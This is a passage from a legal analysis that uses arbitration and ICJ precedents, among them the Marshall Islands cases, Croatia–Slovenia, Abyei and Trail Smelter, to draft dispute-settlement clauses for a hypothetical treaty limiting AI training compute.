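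Arbitration might be useful when a state has hindered International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors for a long time, but there is not yet a question of whether it has diverted nuclear material. Even then, arbitration would be risky for both sides. The IAEA's credibility would suffer if it lost, and a state that lost might look petulant. A state that won might encourage others to bring weak cases.

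This proposal also has a legal difficulty, because the Board can take a dispute away from a future tribunal by its own decision. If a state keeps inspectors out long enough, the Agency can no longer verify non-diversion, and the Board may make the finding that ends the right to arbitrate. The model agreement does not say what should happen to an arbitration that has already begun.

If the imaginary AI treaty copied this model, a tribunal could decide whether B must let inspectors bring their own measuring equipment, but not whether B had ruled out a prohibited training run.

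### The Marshall Islands cases

The United States tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, while it administered the islands for the United Nations. On 24 April 2014 the Marshall Islands filed applications at the International Court of Justice against all nine states that it said possessed nuclear weapons. It relied on Article VI of the NPT, under which each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It also argued that customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, imposes the same duty.

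Six of the Marshall Islands' nine applications went no further because China, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction for such a claim and did not do so when invited. The cases against Britain, India and Pakistan could start because those states had made declarations under Article 36(2) of the Court's Statute, which lets a state accept jurisdiction in advance towards any other state that does the same. The Marshall Islands had deposited its own declaration exactly a year before it filed. India and Pakistan were not parties to the NPT, so Britain was the only one of the nine states that had both accepted jurisdiction and promised to negotiate under Article VI.

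In the British case, *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (ICJ, 2016), the Marshall Islands asked the Court to declare that Britain had broken its duty by failing to pursue negotiations and by improving its nuclear forces. It also asked the Court to order Britain to comply within a year. Britain raised five preliminary objections. The Court decided the case on one of them, holding that no dispute had existed between the two countries on the day the Marshall Islands filed its case.

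The judges split eight to eight on this point, and President Ronny Abraham of France broke the tie with his casting vote. They then voted nine to seven that the case could not proceed to the merits. *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*, a note by the London law firm Fietta, gives the votes in the Indian and Pakistani cases as nine to seven.

All six judges from countries with nuclear weapons voted to uphold Britain's objection, as did the judges from Japan and Italy. The vote does not prove bias, but a government without nuclear weapons might prefer an arbitral tribunal whose members it helps to choose.

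#### Why the Court found no dispute

The Court started from the Mavrommatis definition of a dispute and added a test of knowledge. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016), the evidence must show that the accused state "was aware, or could not have been unaware" that the other state positively opposed its views. The Marshall Islands offered four kinds of evidence:

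- Public statements. In September 2013 its foreign minister urged all nuclear-weapon states to "intensify efforts" towards disarmament, which the Court read as encouragement and not as an accusation. In February 2014, at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, the Marshall Islands did say that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to meet their legal obligations. But Britain was not there, the conference was about the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, and the statement did not say what Britain in particular had done wrong.
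- The lawsuit itself. The Court held that an application cannot create the dispute it asks the judges to decide, because the accused state would then have no chance to respond beforehand.
- Votes at the United Nations. The two countries had voted differently on disarmament, but a single resolution may contain many proposals, and a vote does not reveal a state's legal position on each of them.
- Britain's conduct. Britain was replacing and modernising its weapons, but the Marshall Islands had never told it that this conduct broke the law.

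In the *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Yusuf*, Abdulqawi Yusuf objects to the test of knowledge. He finds no basis for it in the Court's earlier decisions and thinks a dispute in its early stages can develop fully during the proceedings. Abraham himself had expressed reservations when the Court developed this case law, but considered himself bound by it.

The Marshall Islands had no legal duty to protest formally, and the Court rejected Britain's argument that a state must give notice before it sues. But a single letter to London would probably have removed the objection on which the case failed. It is unclear whether the Marshall Islands would then have won, because the Court did not examine Britain's other four objections.

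#### What a notice of claim should contain

State A should therefore write to state B before going to any tribunal. The letter should name the data centre, the dates of the training run and A's estimate of the run's FLOP. It should also cite the treaty article, state plainly that B has broken it, and ask for an answer by a given day. If B does not reply, its silence may help A, because the Court can infer that a dispute exists when a state fails to answer a claim that calls for an answer.

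Treaty drafters can prescribe the form of this notice and a deadline for the reply. The International Court of Justice would still decide for itself whether a dispute exists, but such a rule would make B's knowledge easy to prove. A would also need a record of negotiation under any clause that covers only disputes "not settled by negotiation". Georgia lost a case against Russia in 2011 because it had not tried to negotiate under the treaty it was relying on.

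### Accepting jurisdiction by declaration

The declarations that brought Britain, India and Pakistan before the International Court of Justice cover international law in general. Negotiators can instead let each party choose whether to accept compulsory dispute settlement under a single treaty, as they did in the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Under *Article 11*, published by the UN Environment Programme, a party can declare in writing, when it joins or at any later time, that it accepts arbitration, the Court's jurisdiction or both as compulsory. The article also applies to the convention's protocols unless a protocol provides otherwise.

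A declaration accepting a procedure applies only between parties that have accepted the same one. If one party has chosen arbitration and the other has chosen nothing, the first can still request conciliation. Each party appoints an equal number of members to a conciliation commission, and those members jointly choose a chairman. The commission then makes an award that is final but only "recommendatory", and the parties must consider it in good faith.

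This gives an accuser more than the chemical convention does, because the accuser can ask for an outside opinion on the merits without the other state consenting again. But the article names nobody to appoint B's conciliators if B refuses, whereas the IAEA's model agreement gives that job to the President of the International Court of Justice.

An opt-in clause lets states with different attitudes to courts join the same treaty, and willing states can add their declarations later. But the states most likely to face a complaint have the least reason to opt in. Only three of the nine states that the Marshall Islands accused had made a usable declaration. States can also take consent back. In February 2017 Britain replaced its declaration with one that requires six months' written notice of a claim. The new declaration also excludes disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear-weapon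 states in the NPT accept the Court's jurisdiction and take part in the case. A treaty could prevent that kind of retreat by fixing a minimum period for each declaration or by protecting claims that a state has already notified.

### Can states arbitrate arms control disputes?

Dunworth, writing for UNIDIR, finds it "striking" how rarely states use outside procedures for disputes over weapons of mass destruction compared with disputes in other fields. In another UNIDIR study, *Tools for Compliance and Enforcement from Beyond WMD Regimes* (2021), Revill, Katz and colleagues report that states have used neither arbitration nor adjudication under the IAEA safeguards agreements or the Chemical Weapons Convention. They suggest that governments may be unwilling to treat national security like trade.

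In *Arbitrating arms control disputes*, Fry (2008) argues that arbitration is possible, partly because states have already left room for it in their treaties. Safeguards agreements provide for it explicitly, and he reads the Chemical Weapons Convention as providing indirectly "for the possibility of international arbitration". Article XIV of the convention supports his reading, since it allows any peaceful means the parties choose and lets the Executive Council help in whatever way it thinks appropriate. Fry recognises that states are reluctant to arbitrate politically sensitive disputes, so on his account the main obstacle is governments' unwillingness.

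Revill and colleagues add that weapons treaties might benefit from courts or arbitration because their negotiators often choose ambiguous wording to reach agreement, leaving the parties to argue about it afterwards. For example, states read the Chemical Weapons Convention differently and so were uneven in opening parts of their chemical industries to inspection. A tribunal could settle such a question largely from the text and the negotiating record.

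The view opposed to Fry's is that weapons touch a state's vital interests. The legal scholar J.M. Beard, whom Revill and colleagues quote, wrote in 2007 that third-party rulings on vague arms control terms are generally "an unacceptable threat to the sovereignty and national security of states", especially powerful ones. Governments have mostly behaved as this view predicts, but that does not show that judges are incapable of deciding such questions. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice interpreted Article VI of the NPT and held unanimously that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring the talks to a conclusion. The same year it accepted jurisdiction under the Treaty of Amity in Iran's case about American naval attacks on oil platforms. States have also accepted binding arbitration for most safeguards questions, excluding only the one closest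 to the suspicion that a state is building a bomb.

Secrecy helped to keep American and Soviet disputes away from outsiders, but it is hardly an objection if A and B accept the same facts and disagree about what "weather model" means. Fry's proposal is therefore more convincing for disputes over terms, and perhaps over agreed methods of measurement, than for disputes over hidden facts.

Courts are also slow. The Marshall Islands waited almost two and a half years to learn that the judges would not hear its case. The World Trade Organization's official timetable is shorter, usually nine months from the creation of a panel, or a year with an appeal. Even that is too slow to catch a training run in progress, and a tribunal cannot replace an inspection that starts within hours. But arbitration and inspection can proceed at the same time. The safeguards model lets the Board demand urgent action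 from a state even if an arbitration is under way.

The trade system also offers the most hopeful evidence on enforcement. The World Trade Organization put compliance with its rulings at around 90 per cent in 2015. A state that wins a case can get permission to raise tariffs against a loser that does not comply. Arms control has no obvious equivalent. If one state answered another's illegal training run with one of its own, it would damage the treaty it was trying to enforce.

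Even the World Trade Organization's dispute system depends on the consent of powerful members. The United States blocked new appointments to its Appellate Body, and the last member's term ended in November 2020. After that, a losing state could avoid a ruling by appealing, because no judges were left to hear the appeal. The safeguards agreements are better protected against blocked appointments, because an outsider can appoint the missing arbitrators.

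## How a special agreement sets the task and the law

Two states that have accepted no compulsory procedure can still arbitrate a dispute by writing a special agreement for it. Each already knows the weak points of its own case, so they bargain hard over which questions the tribunal will answer and which law it will apply. Croatia and Slovenia signed such an agreement in Stockholm on 4 November 2009. The arbitration continued after a scandal halfway through and produced an award, which Croatia still rejects.

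Slovenia and Croatia, both former republics of Yugoslavia, declared independence on 25 June 1991. They disagreed about parts of their land border and about a bay at the northern end of the Adriatic, which Slovenes call the Bay of Piran. Slovenia has a short coast between Italy and Croatia and wanted its own access to the high seas. Expert groups, a diplomatic commission and an American mediator failed to settle the dispute. Slovenia joined the European Union in 2004, and in December 2008 it held up seven chapters of Croatia's membership talks. Olli Rehn, the European commissioner for enlargement, then drafted successive compromises until both governments could sign one.

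In *The Maritime Aspects of the Award in the Arbitration between Croatia and Slovenia*, Nigel Bankes describes how the two states bargained over the law the tribunal would apply. Croatia wanted international law, while Slovenia wanted the tribunal to weigh Slovenia's "vital interests" and decide *ex aequo et bono* (by what is fair instead of by law). The agreement's articles on the tribunal's task and the applicable law contain neither phrase, although "vital interests" appears in the preamble.

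### The 2009 agreement clause by clause

The *Arbitration Agreement* between Croatia and Slovenia has eleven short articles. Article 2 provides for five arbitrators. The two governments together choose the president and two members from a list drawn up by the European Commission. If they cannot agree within fifteen days, the President of the International Court of Justice chooses from the same list. Each government then appoints one more arbitrator. If it fails to do so, the tribunal's president makes the appointment, so neither side can stop the case by leaving a seat empty. The same rules apply when an arbitrator dies or resigns.

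Article 3 required the tribunal to determine the course of the land and sea boundary, "Slovenia's junction to the High Sea", and the regime for using the relevant waters. The governments had a month to specify the details. If they failed, the tribunal was to work out the scope of the dispute from their pleadings, so a disagreement over scope could not delay the case. The tribunal could also interpret the agreement, so neither government could impose its own reading.

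The word "junction" let both governments sign without agreeing on what it meant. Five days after the signing, Croatia declared that nothing in the agreement meant it consented to Slovenia's claim to territorial contact with the high seas. Slovenia denied having accepted that declaration. The Croatian jurist Ibler (2012), in *Arbitration Agreement between the Government of the Republic of Croatia...*, called the second and third tasks so unclear and "senseless" that the tribunal should treat them as nonexistent. That goes too far, since the tribunal gave them a meaning. But because the word was vague, the arbitrators had to settle a point that the negotiators had failed to resolve.

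Under Article 4, the tribunal had to fix the boundary by international law alone. For the other two tasks, it could also apply equity and "the principle of good neighbourly relations" to reach a fair and just result. This kept fairness from affecting the boundary but gave Slovenia some hope of access to the sea if the boundary went against it.

Article 5 set a cut-off date, which lawyers call the critical date. Nothing either side did or wrote unilaterally after 25 June 1991 could count. Without such a rule, a state can improve its case while it waits, for example by sending out more patrols or printing new maps. Article 8 similarly protected the papers either side had presented in the EU membership talks, so that a government could offer concessions there without having them used against it later.

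The remaining articles deal with procedure and performance:

- Each side had twelve months to file its first written case. A set of rules from the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an organisation in The Hague that administers arbitrations, filled any gaps in procedure. The arbitrators could take expert advice, and they decided procedural questions by majority, so one party's objection could not halt the case.
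- The proceedings were confidential. The award had to give reasons, but no arbitrator could attach a separate opinion, which kept a losing government from quoting a dissent by the arbitrator it had appointed.
- Both sides had to avoid aggravating the dispute, and the tribunal could order interim measures to enforce this.
- The award was binding and a "definitive settlement". Each state had six months to carry it out, changing its own laws if necessary, so neither could plead that domestic law stood in the way.

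Slovenia also promised to lift its objections to Croatia's EU membership. The arbitration deadlines began to run only when Croatia signed its accession treaty in December 2011. Croatia joined the Union in July 2013, four years before the award, and by then Slovenia had given up its strongest means of pressure.

### Three tasks under two sets of law

| Task | Law | Decision in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
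| Land and sea boundary | International law | A line that gives Slovenia about three-quarters of the bay |
| Slovenia's junction to the High Sea | International law, equity and good neighbourly relations | A corridor about 2.5 nautical miles wide through Croatia's territorial sea |
| Regime for using the waters | International law, equity and good neighbourly relations | Free passage in the corridor for all traffic to and from Slovenia |

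The tribunal took the tasks in order. According to Bankes, it reasoned that performing them together would make it hard to respect the deliberate distinction between the two sets of law. It therefore fixed the whole boundary first, without considering whether the line left Slovenia enough room.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration summarises the results in *Tribunal Determines Land and Maritime Boundaries in Final Award* (2017). The two countries already agreed on more than 90 per cent of the land boundary. In the bay, Croatia asked for a line down the middle and Slovenia claimed all of the water. The tribunal looked at which republic had regulated fishing and sent police patrols there before independence, and drew a line between the two claims. Outside the bay, it started with a line at equal distances from the two coasts, then moved it in Slovenia's favour because a Croatian headland, Cape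 Savudrija, had a disproportionate effect on the line.

After this first step, Slovenia's territorial sea still did not touch the high seas. The tribunal then turned to the wider law and created the corridor. The corridor remains Croatian, and Croatia keeps its rights to the fish and the seabed but may not stop or board ships on their way to or from Slovenia. The tribunal called this regime different from any in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. It probably could not have imposed such a regime if Article 4 had confined it to existing law.

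Croatia had argued that "junction" meant only a right of access, which Slovenia already had. Slovenia replied that the agreement listed the junction and the regime as separate tasks, so a tribunal that dealt only with navigation rights would leave one of its questions unanswered. The arbitrators accepted this part of Slovenia's argument and gave "junction" a physical meaning. A list of numbered questions helps protect each party against a tribunal that would prefer to skip one.

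### The private contacts of 2015

The Permanent Court of Arbitration records in *Arbitration Between the Republic of Croatia and the Republic of Slovenia* that the two countries had filed over two thousand exhibits and maps by the summer of 2015. The hearing had ended a year earlier, and the tribunal had announced that it would issue its award on 17 December. On 22 July, a Croatian and a Serbian newspaper published recordings of two telephone calls between Jernej Sekolec, the arbitrator Slovenia had appointed, and Simona Drenik, one of Slovenia's two agents in the case.

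The transcripts appear in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Partial Award* (2016). Sekolec told Drenik which issues the tribunal seemed likely to decide for or against Slovenia. They discussed how Sekolec might win over another arbitrator at a private dinner. Drenik also offered to put documents on Sekolec's computer so that he would appear to be their author.

Both resigned within days. Slovenia appointed Ronny Abraham, then President of the International Court of Justice, who resigned within a week. Croatia's arbitrator, Budislav Vukas, resigned on 30 July, the same day Croatia announced it was ending the arbitration agreement. It relied on Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows a state to terminate a bilateral treaty if the other party commits a "material breach". Croatia took no further part in the case. The tribunal's president, Gilbert Guillaume,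 used his power under Article 2 to fill both empty seats.

The new tribunal held a hearing that only Slovenia attended, and in June 2016 it decided unanimously to continue. A state cannot stop a case by withdrawing from it, but the arbitrators still had to deal with three objections:

1. Croatia denied that the tribunal could rule on whether the agreement had ended. The tribunal answered that an international court or tribunal decides on its own jurisdiction unless the parties have agreed otherwise. If it could not, any party could escape arbitration by claiming that the agreement was no longer in force.
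2. Croatia said that Sekolec had contaminated the record. The tribunal gave both governments the two documents he had submitted and found nothing in them that was not already in the pleadings. One of the two had never reached the other arbitrators. The tribunal disregarded the notes that Sekolec and Vukas had written, offered to consider reopening the oral hearing, and undertook to examine the whole case afresh.
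3. Croatia said that the breach entitled it to leave. The tribunal held Slovenia responsible for what its agent had done, even though Slovenia said she had acted without authority. But a breach is "material" only if it defeats the treaty's object and purpose. The remaining purpose was to settle the border dispute, and a repaired tribunal could still do that.

Croatia had asked how the arbitrators could tell which of Sekolec's arguments had come from Slovenia. They replied that it did not matter, since all of those arguments were already on file. The second answer is the weakest part of this reasoning, because three of the five arbitrators had deliberated with Sekolec for months and were in effect vouching for their own judgment. Slovenia had to advance the extra costs.

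The opposite ruling would have been risky too, because a state that expects to lose could use any misconduct by the other side to escape the award. Croatia had already written in June 2015 that the award "might be unfavourable" to it. Zoran Milanović, who was prime minister when Croatia withdrew, later called the withdrawal one of his favourite decisions and said that Slovenia had blackmailed Croatia into the arbitration. These statements suggest that Croatia had other reasons for wanting to leave the arbitration, though they don't excuse Slovenia's conduct.

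The agreement had no clause on what one party could do if the other cheated, so the tribunal had to rely on the general law of treaties. Drafters can address this by specifying that, after misconduct, the arbitrator is replaced and the contacts are disclosed, and that the case ends only if the remaining arbitrators, or an outside authority, find that the damage cannot be repaired.

### What became of the award

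Croatia declared on 29 June 2017, the day the award was issued, that the award had no effect. Slovenia wrote the new border into its law, while Croatia continued to apply a line down the middle of the bay.

Slovenia then sued Croatia in the Court of Justice of the European Union. In its *Judgment in Case C-457/18 Slovenia v Croatia* (January 2020), the court held that it had no jurisdiction because the alleged breaches of EU law all depended on a breach of the arbitration agreement, which was not part of EU law. The court reminded both states of their duty to work sincerely for a definitive legal solution, and said they could submit the dispute to it under a new special agreement. Advocate General Priit Pikamäe, who advised the court in the case, had pointed out that no binding mechanism independent of the states' will ensures that they carry out such awards. The European Court of Human Rights'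 *Chelleri and Others v. Croatia* (2024) quotes his opinion at length.

Fishermen have borne much of the burden, as each country fines the other's boats in the disputed water. By April 2024 the human rights court had received 451 applications from the Slovenian side against Croatia and more than 800 from Croatians against Slovenia. It rejected three of the Slovenian complaints that month. On 6 October 2026 it found that Slovenian courts had denied one Croatian fisherman a fair trial, but it did not rule on whether the award was valid, according to 24sata's *Hrvatski ribar pobijedio Sloveniju*. The court in the Slovenian port of Koper has decided 3,345 cases involving Croatian fishermen since the award, according to Delo's *Sodni remi med hrvaškimi ribiči in Slovenijo*.

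Italy's new economic zone in the Adriatic took effect in January 2026. Croatia already had one, so no international water remained between the two, and the Slovenian news report *Hrvaška navdušena, Slovenija izgubila izhod na odprto morje* (2026) concluded that Slovenia had finally lost its access to the open sea. That is legally doubtful. The tribunal had defined "High Sea" as all the water beyond the territorial seas because states might one day claim economic zones there, and ships keep their freedom of navigation in such zones. In practice, the obstacle is still Croatia's refusal to recognise the corridor.

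Carrying out part of the award also requires Croatia's cooperation. The award's coordinates fix the maritime border, but a joint commission has to mark the land border on the ground. In 2024, Slovenia's foreign ministry was still calling on Croatia to appoint one (*Statement by the Ministry of Foreign and European Affairs on the ECtHR decision*). In September 2026, the two countries' foreign ministers agreed to deal with open questions gradually and pragmatically, according to *Od arbitraže do meje* (2026).

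### When a tribunal goes beyond its task

A losing state has a stronger reason to reject an award if the tribunal answered the wrong question. The United States used this argument against Mexico in 1911. In a 1910 convention, the two countries had asked a commission to decide only whether the United States or Mexico held title to the Chamizal, a tract near El Paso that the Rio Grande had moved from the Mexican side to the American. A majority of the commission divided the land between them. The division was probably sensible, but the United States refused to accept the award, partly because neither country had asked for a division. The dispute lasted until 1963, when the two governments agreed on a settlement close to what the commission had decided.

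The opposite complaint is that a tribunal left something undecided. In 1985 Guinea-Bissau and Senegal asked three arbitrators whether a 1960 exchange of letters between France and Portugal still fixed their sea boundary and, if not, to draw a new line. In 1989 the arbitrators found that the letters governed some maritime zones, such as the territorial sea and the continental shelf, but not the economic zone, which did not exist in law in 1960. They treated this as a yes and drew no line. Guinea-Bissau challenged the award, but the International Court of Justice upheld it in 1991. The Court reasoned that the award would be invalid only if the arbitrators had clearly breached the competence the two states had given them, and the states had not said what should happen if the answer was partly yes.

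In both agreements, the parties assumed that the answer would be all or nothing. The facts about a training run could easily be mixed, for instance if part of the run trained a weather model and part trained something else.

### Two ways to narrow the task

States that fear a wide-ranging judgment can ask a narrower question. The government of Sudan and the Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army, which had fought each other in a long civil war, did so in 2008. Their peace agreement had created a commission to determine the boundaries of Abyei, an oil-producing area between northern and southern Sudan. Its mandate was to define "the area of the nine Ngok Dinka chiefdoms transferred to Kordofan in 1905". The commission's five outside experts issued a report in 2005 that was supposed to be final and binding, but the government rejected it, saying the experts had exceeded their mandate.

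The arbitration agreement of July 2008 required the tribunal to decide first whether the experts had exceeded their mandate. If they had not, the tribunal had to order the full implementation of their report. It could define the area itself only if they had. This protected the Movement from having to argue the whole case again and gave the government a review of the report it disputed.

The outcome depended on how strictly the tribunal would examine the experts' work. The mandate could refer to the land transferred in 1905 or to the land where the nine chiefdoms lived, and the experts had chosen the second reading. In its award of July 2009, the tribunal asked only whether that reading was reasonable, and held that it was. But it found that the experts had exceeded their mandate over parts of the boundary for which they had given insufficient reasons. It moved the northern limit south and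 drew new eastern and western limits, the eastern one leaving the Heglig oil field outside the area.

The agreement did not mention a partial excess of mandate, so the Abyei tribunal kept the sound parts of the report and replaced the others. The arbitrators in the Guinea-Bissau case, by contrast, had not gone beyond the text of their agreement. Awn Al-Khasawneh, one of the five Abyei arbitrators, dissented. The award did not bring peace to the area, and Sudanese forces occupied Abyei town in May 2011.

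Gabon and Equatorial Guinea narrowed their case differently. They disputed three small islands, Mbanié, Cocotiers and Conga, as well as their land and sea boundaries. In a special agreement signed in 2016, they asked the International Court of Justice to decide only which of the legal titles, treaties and conventions they invoked had the force of law between them. They did not ask it to draw the boundaries. Gabon relied on the Bata Convention, a document from 1974, but nobody could produce an original.

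On 19 May 2025 the Court held that the Bata Convention was not a binding treaty. It found that a 1900 convention between France and Spain governed the land boundary, and that title to the islands rested on the title Spain held when Equatorial Guinea became independent in 1968. That effectively decided the dispute over the islands in Equatorial Guinea's favour. The two governments still have to draw the sea boundary themselves, under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

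States that do not trust a tribunal with the whole question of compliance could ask it a narrower one. If experts have already measured a training run, A and B could ask only whether those experts followed their instructions. The Indus Waters Treaty also separates technical questions from legal ones, sending the technical ones to a neutral expert. A and B could instead ask the tribunal which version of a technical definition binds them, then apply it themselves. This works only if they can agree on the facts, and it leaves A without a finding of breach.

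### Trail Smelter

The closest precedent for a technical question is an arbitration over sulphur fumes from a large smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about eleven kilometres north of the American border. A private company ran the smelter, and its fumes drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and trees in the state of Washington. In a convention signed in April 1935, Canada agreed to pay 350,000 dollars for damage done before 1932, and the two governments sent the rest of the dispute to arbitration. Canada accepted responsibility for the fumes, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether a company's conduct could be attributed to the state.

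Article III asked four questions:

1. Had the smelter caused damage in Washington since 1 January 1932, and what compensation was due?
2. If it had, should it have to refrain from causing damage in future, and to what extent?
3. What measures or regime, if any, should the smelter adopt?
4. What compensation, if any, was due because of the answers to the second and third questions?

The first question concerned the past, but the next two concerned the future, so the tribunal could do more than award damages. The phrase "to what extent" also let it restrict the smelter's operations without closing it.

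The tribunal had to apply both international law and practice and the law and practice that the United States followed in similar cases. It also had to consider the governments' wish for a solution "just to all parties concerned". Including US law gave the tribunal a developed body of law to draw on, since in 1935 there were hardly any international decisions on air pollution, while the US Supreme Court had already decided disputes between American states over fumes and polluted water. In 1941 the tribunal said that it did not have to choose between the two because the American decisions were consistent with international law.

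Each government appointed a scientist to assist the three arbitrators. Investigators could enter the properties where landowners reported damage. In April 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000 for damage up to October 1937, but decided it did not yet know enough to set permanent rules, so it ordered a trial period until October 1940. During the trial, two technical consultants supervised measurements of the weather and the gas, and tested different limits on the smelter's operation.

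In its final award of March 1941, the tribunal held that no state may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. It required the smelter to keep instruments running and set hourly limits on its sulphur emissions, which varied with the season, the time of day, the wind and the turbulence of the air. If one government later wanted to change these limits and the other refused, two scientists would decide, with a third to break a deadlock. The tribunal also provided for compensation if the smelter caused damage despite the controls.

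For A and B, the most useful part of this precedent is the trial period. If its special agreement allows, a tribunal that lacks good measurements can order more before it sets a permanent rule. But the smelter's owners wanted to keep it running for years, and scientists could keep measuring the fumes, which returned every season. Experts have fewer chances to measure a computation that has already finished. The United States and Canada were also friendly neighbours arguing about farm damage, with few secrets at stake, so the case is a poor guide to how a state would treat experts at a military data centre.

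### Specimen clauses for a training run

The following clauses adapt these precedents to the dispute between A and B. In them, Article 2 of the invented treaty sets the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, and Article 3 contains the exception for weather forecasting.

**Task of the Tribunal**

1. The Tribunal shall answer these questions:
   - (a) Did the training of the model named in Annex 1, at the data centre named there, between 1 March and 31 May, use more than 10²⁶ FLOP?
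   - (b) Was it a weather-forecasting model within Article 3 of the Treaty?
   - (c) Did State B breach Article 2 of the Treaty by carrying out or allowing that training?
   - (d) If so, what must State B do to prevent a repetition, and for how long?
2. The Tribunal may answer questions (a) to (c) with "yes", "no" or "not established". It shall give reasons for each answer and, for question (a), the range of FLOP that the evidence supports.
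3. The Tribunal shall answer questions (a) and (b) separately, whatever its answer to the other.
4. The Tribunal shall make no finding of breach about any other model, data centre or period.

**Applicable law**

1. For question (a), the Tribunal shall use the counting method in Annex 2 and no other.
2. For questions (b) and (c), it shall apply the Treaty as it stood on 1 March, and international law on the interpretation of treaties and the responsibility of States.
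3. For question (d), it shall apply the same law and may also consider fairness, including the cost to State B and its need to protect secrets.
4. Neither State may rely on a statement or record that it made alone after State A's written notice of the dispute, except to explain an earlier record.

Naming the model, the site and the dates limits what B has to reveal, which should make it easier for B to sign. But it also means A could lose if the run began in February, so A should insist on a window wide enough to cover its doubts about the dates. Question (a) refers to the training of a model rather than to a single run because B could otherwise divide the work into several runs, each below the limit.

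The third possible answer, "not established", guards against the difficulty in the Chamizal case. A tribunal that can answer only "yes" or "no" may be tempted to invent a compromise if the evidence is poor. With the third answer, it neither condemns B nor clears it, and both governments can at least see from the range of FLOP how far apart they still are. Paragraph 3 deals with the problem in Guinea-Bissau's case by requiring the tribunal to answer both of the first two questions, whatever its answer to either one. This can create some unnecessary work, for example if the run turns out to be well below the limit.

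The words "or allowing" in question (c) cover the case in which a foreign company rented the machines. They help A only if the treaty obliges B to control such companies, since a special agreement that only refers the question of a breach to the tribunal should not create a new duty. Question (d) comes from the Trail Smelter arbitration. B might agree to it more readily if it set a maximum period, and a cautious B would also exclude any order to hand over the model.

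The separate rules of law follow the agreement between Croatia and Slovenia. The arbitrators can consider fairness only at question (d), so they cannot lower the FLOP count to make the result more acceptable. The cut-off in the last paragraph covers only records that one state makes alone, so it stops B from producing a convenient new log but still lets the tribunal use readings that inspectors take after the notice.

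A and B would probably argue longest over Annex 2, unless the treaty already set a counting method they could copy into it.

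## Why the boundary model fails for compute and capabilities

Croatia and Slovenia asked their tribunal mainly to set their boundary, and many other states have used special agreements for the same purpose. A tribunal setting a boundary can rely on things that a tribunal counting FLOP or judging what an AI model can do would lack.

The Eritrea–Ethiopia Boundary Commission had most of these advantages, but the border it set was still not marked on the ground. Eritrea became independent of Ethiopia in April 1993, and the two countries went to war in May 1998. In the Algiers Agreement of December 2000, they ended the fighting and agreed to let five arbitrators in The Hague settle their border. As the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Eritrea-Ethiopia Boundary Commission* explains, the arbitrators had to delimit the border (decide where it runs) and then demarcate it (mark it on the ground).

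### What boundary tribunals rely on

The land between the two countries does not move, so if either side doubted a survey, surveyors could repeat it. Only the rivers move, so the *Annex to the Commission's Statement of 27 November 2006* (2006) gives the points on land to the nearest metre and lets the points in rivers follow the main channel.

By contrast, nobody can measure a training run once the chips have stopped. The run leaves a model, and perhaps logs, saved intermediate versions and electricity bills. Inspectors can repeat parts of the computation if the operator has kept the code and data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides for such repeats. This draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the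 development of AI far beyond human ability. A successful repeat shows that the declared run is genuine, but it does not rule out undeclared work on the same chips unless the declared work accounts for all of their time.

Boundary evidence is also mostly old. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Boundary Commission's *Decision regarding delimitation of the border between Eritrea and Ethiopia* (2002) started from three colonial treaties of 1900, 1902 and 1908, then considered maps, acts of government on the ground, and diplomatic exchanges. Officials had produced many of these records decades before the war, without knowing which side they would help, and both governments could search for copies. Evidence about a training run is recent, and the accused state or a company on its territory holds nearly all of it.

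The Commission could also set a cut-off date. It determined the border as it stood on the day of Eritrea's independence, and considered later events only if they continued an established line of conduct or amounted to an express agreement. It also gave the place names in the treaties the meaning they had when the treaties were signed. A and B can exclude records that one of them makes after the quarrel begins, but the technology will still change, and a tribunal may have to decide whether "training run" covers a method invented after the treaty was signed. The limits may change too. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the treaty's technical body can change a FLOP limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk, and the change lasts thirty days without further approval. The limit could therefore change partway through a month-long training run.

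A boundary tribunal has to draw a line however thin the evidence, because a finding of "not established" would leave a gap in the frontier. It can ask which side has the better claim, or fall back on geometry, as the Commission did in the eastern sector, where the 1908 treaty prescribed a geometric method. Neither approach works for a compute limit. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and the evidence supports any figure between 7 × 10²³ and 1.3 × 10²⁴, taking the midpoint doesn't show whether the limit was exceeded, and the correct finding is "not established".

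Finally, a boundary tribunal answers its question once, but B could start another training run the morning after an award. Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation, so the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²³ in two years. A finding that B's data centre is too small to be dangerous would soon be out of date.

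### How Eritrea and Ethiopia left their border unmarked

The Commission delivered its unanimous decision on 13 April 2002, and both governments promptly accepted it. The decision put Badme, the town at the centre of the conflict, in Eritrea. The arbitrators had already appointed a chief surveyor and opened field offices in both capitals, and they now prepared to put up boundary pillars.

In January 2003 Ethiopia asked the Eritrea-Ethiopia Boundary Commission to adjust the line where it would divide villages or cut roads. Eritrea wanted no change. *Statement by the Commission* (2006) recalls that the Commission told both states that, without their express authority, it could depart from the line only where following it was manifestly impracticable. The Algiers Agreement had also barred the Commission from basing its decision on fairness. This narrow mandate gave the arbitrators a good defence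 against any charge that they had exceeded their powers, but it left them little power to move the line to avoid dividing a village.

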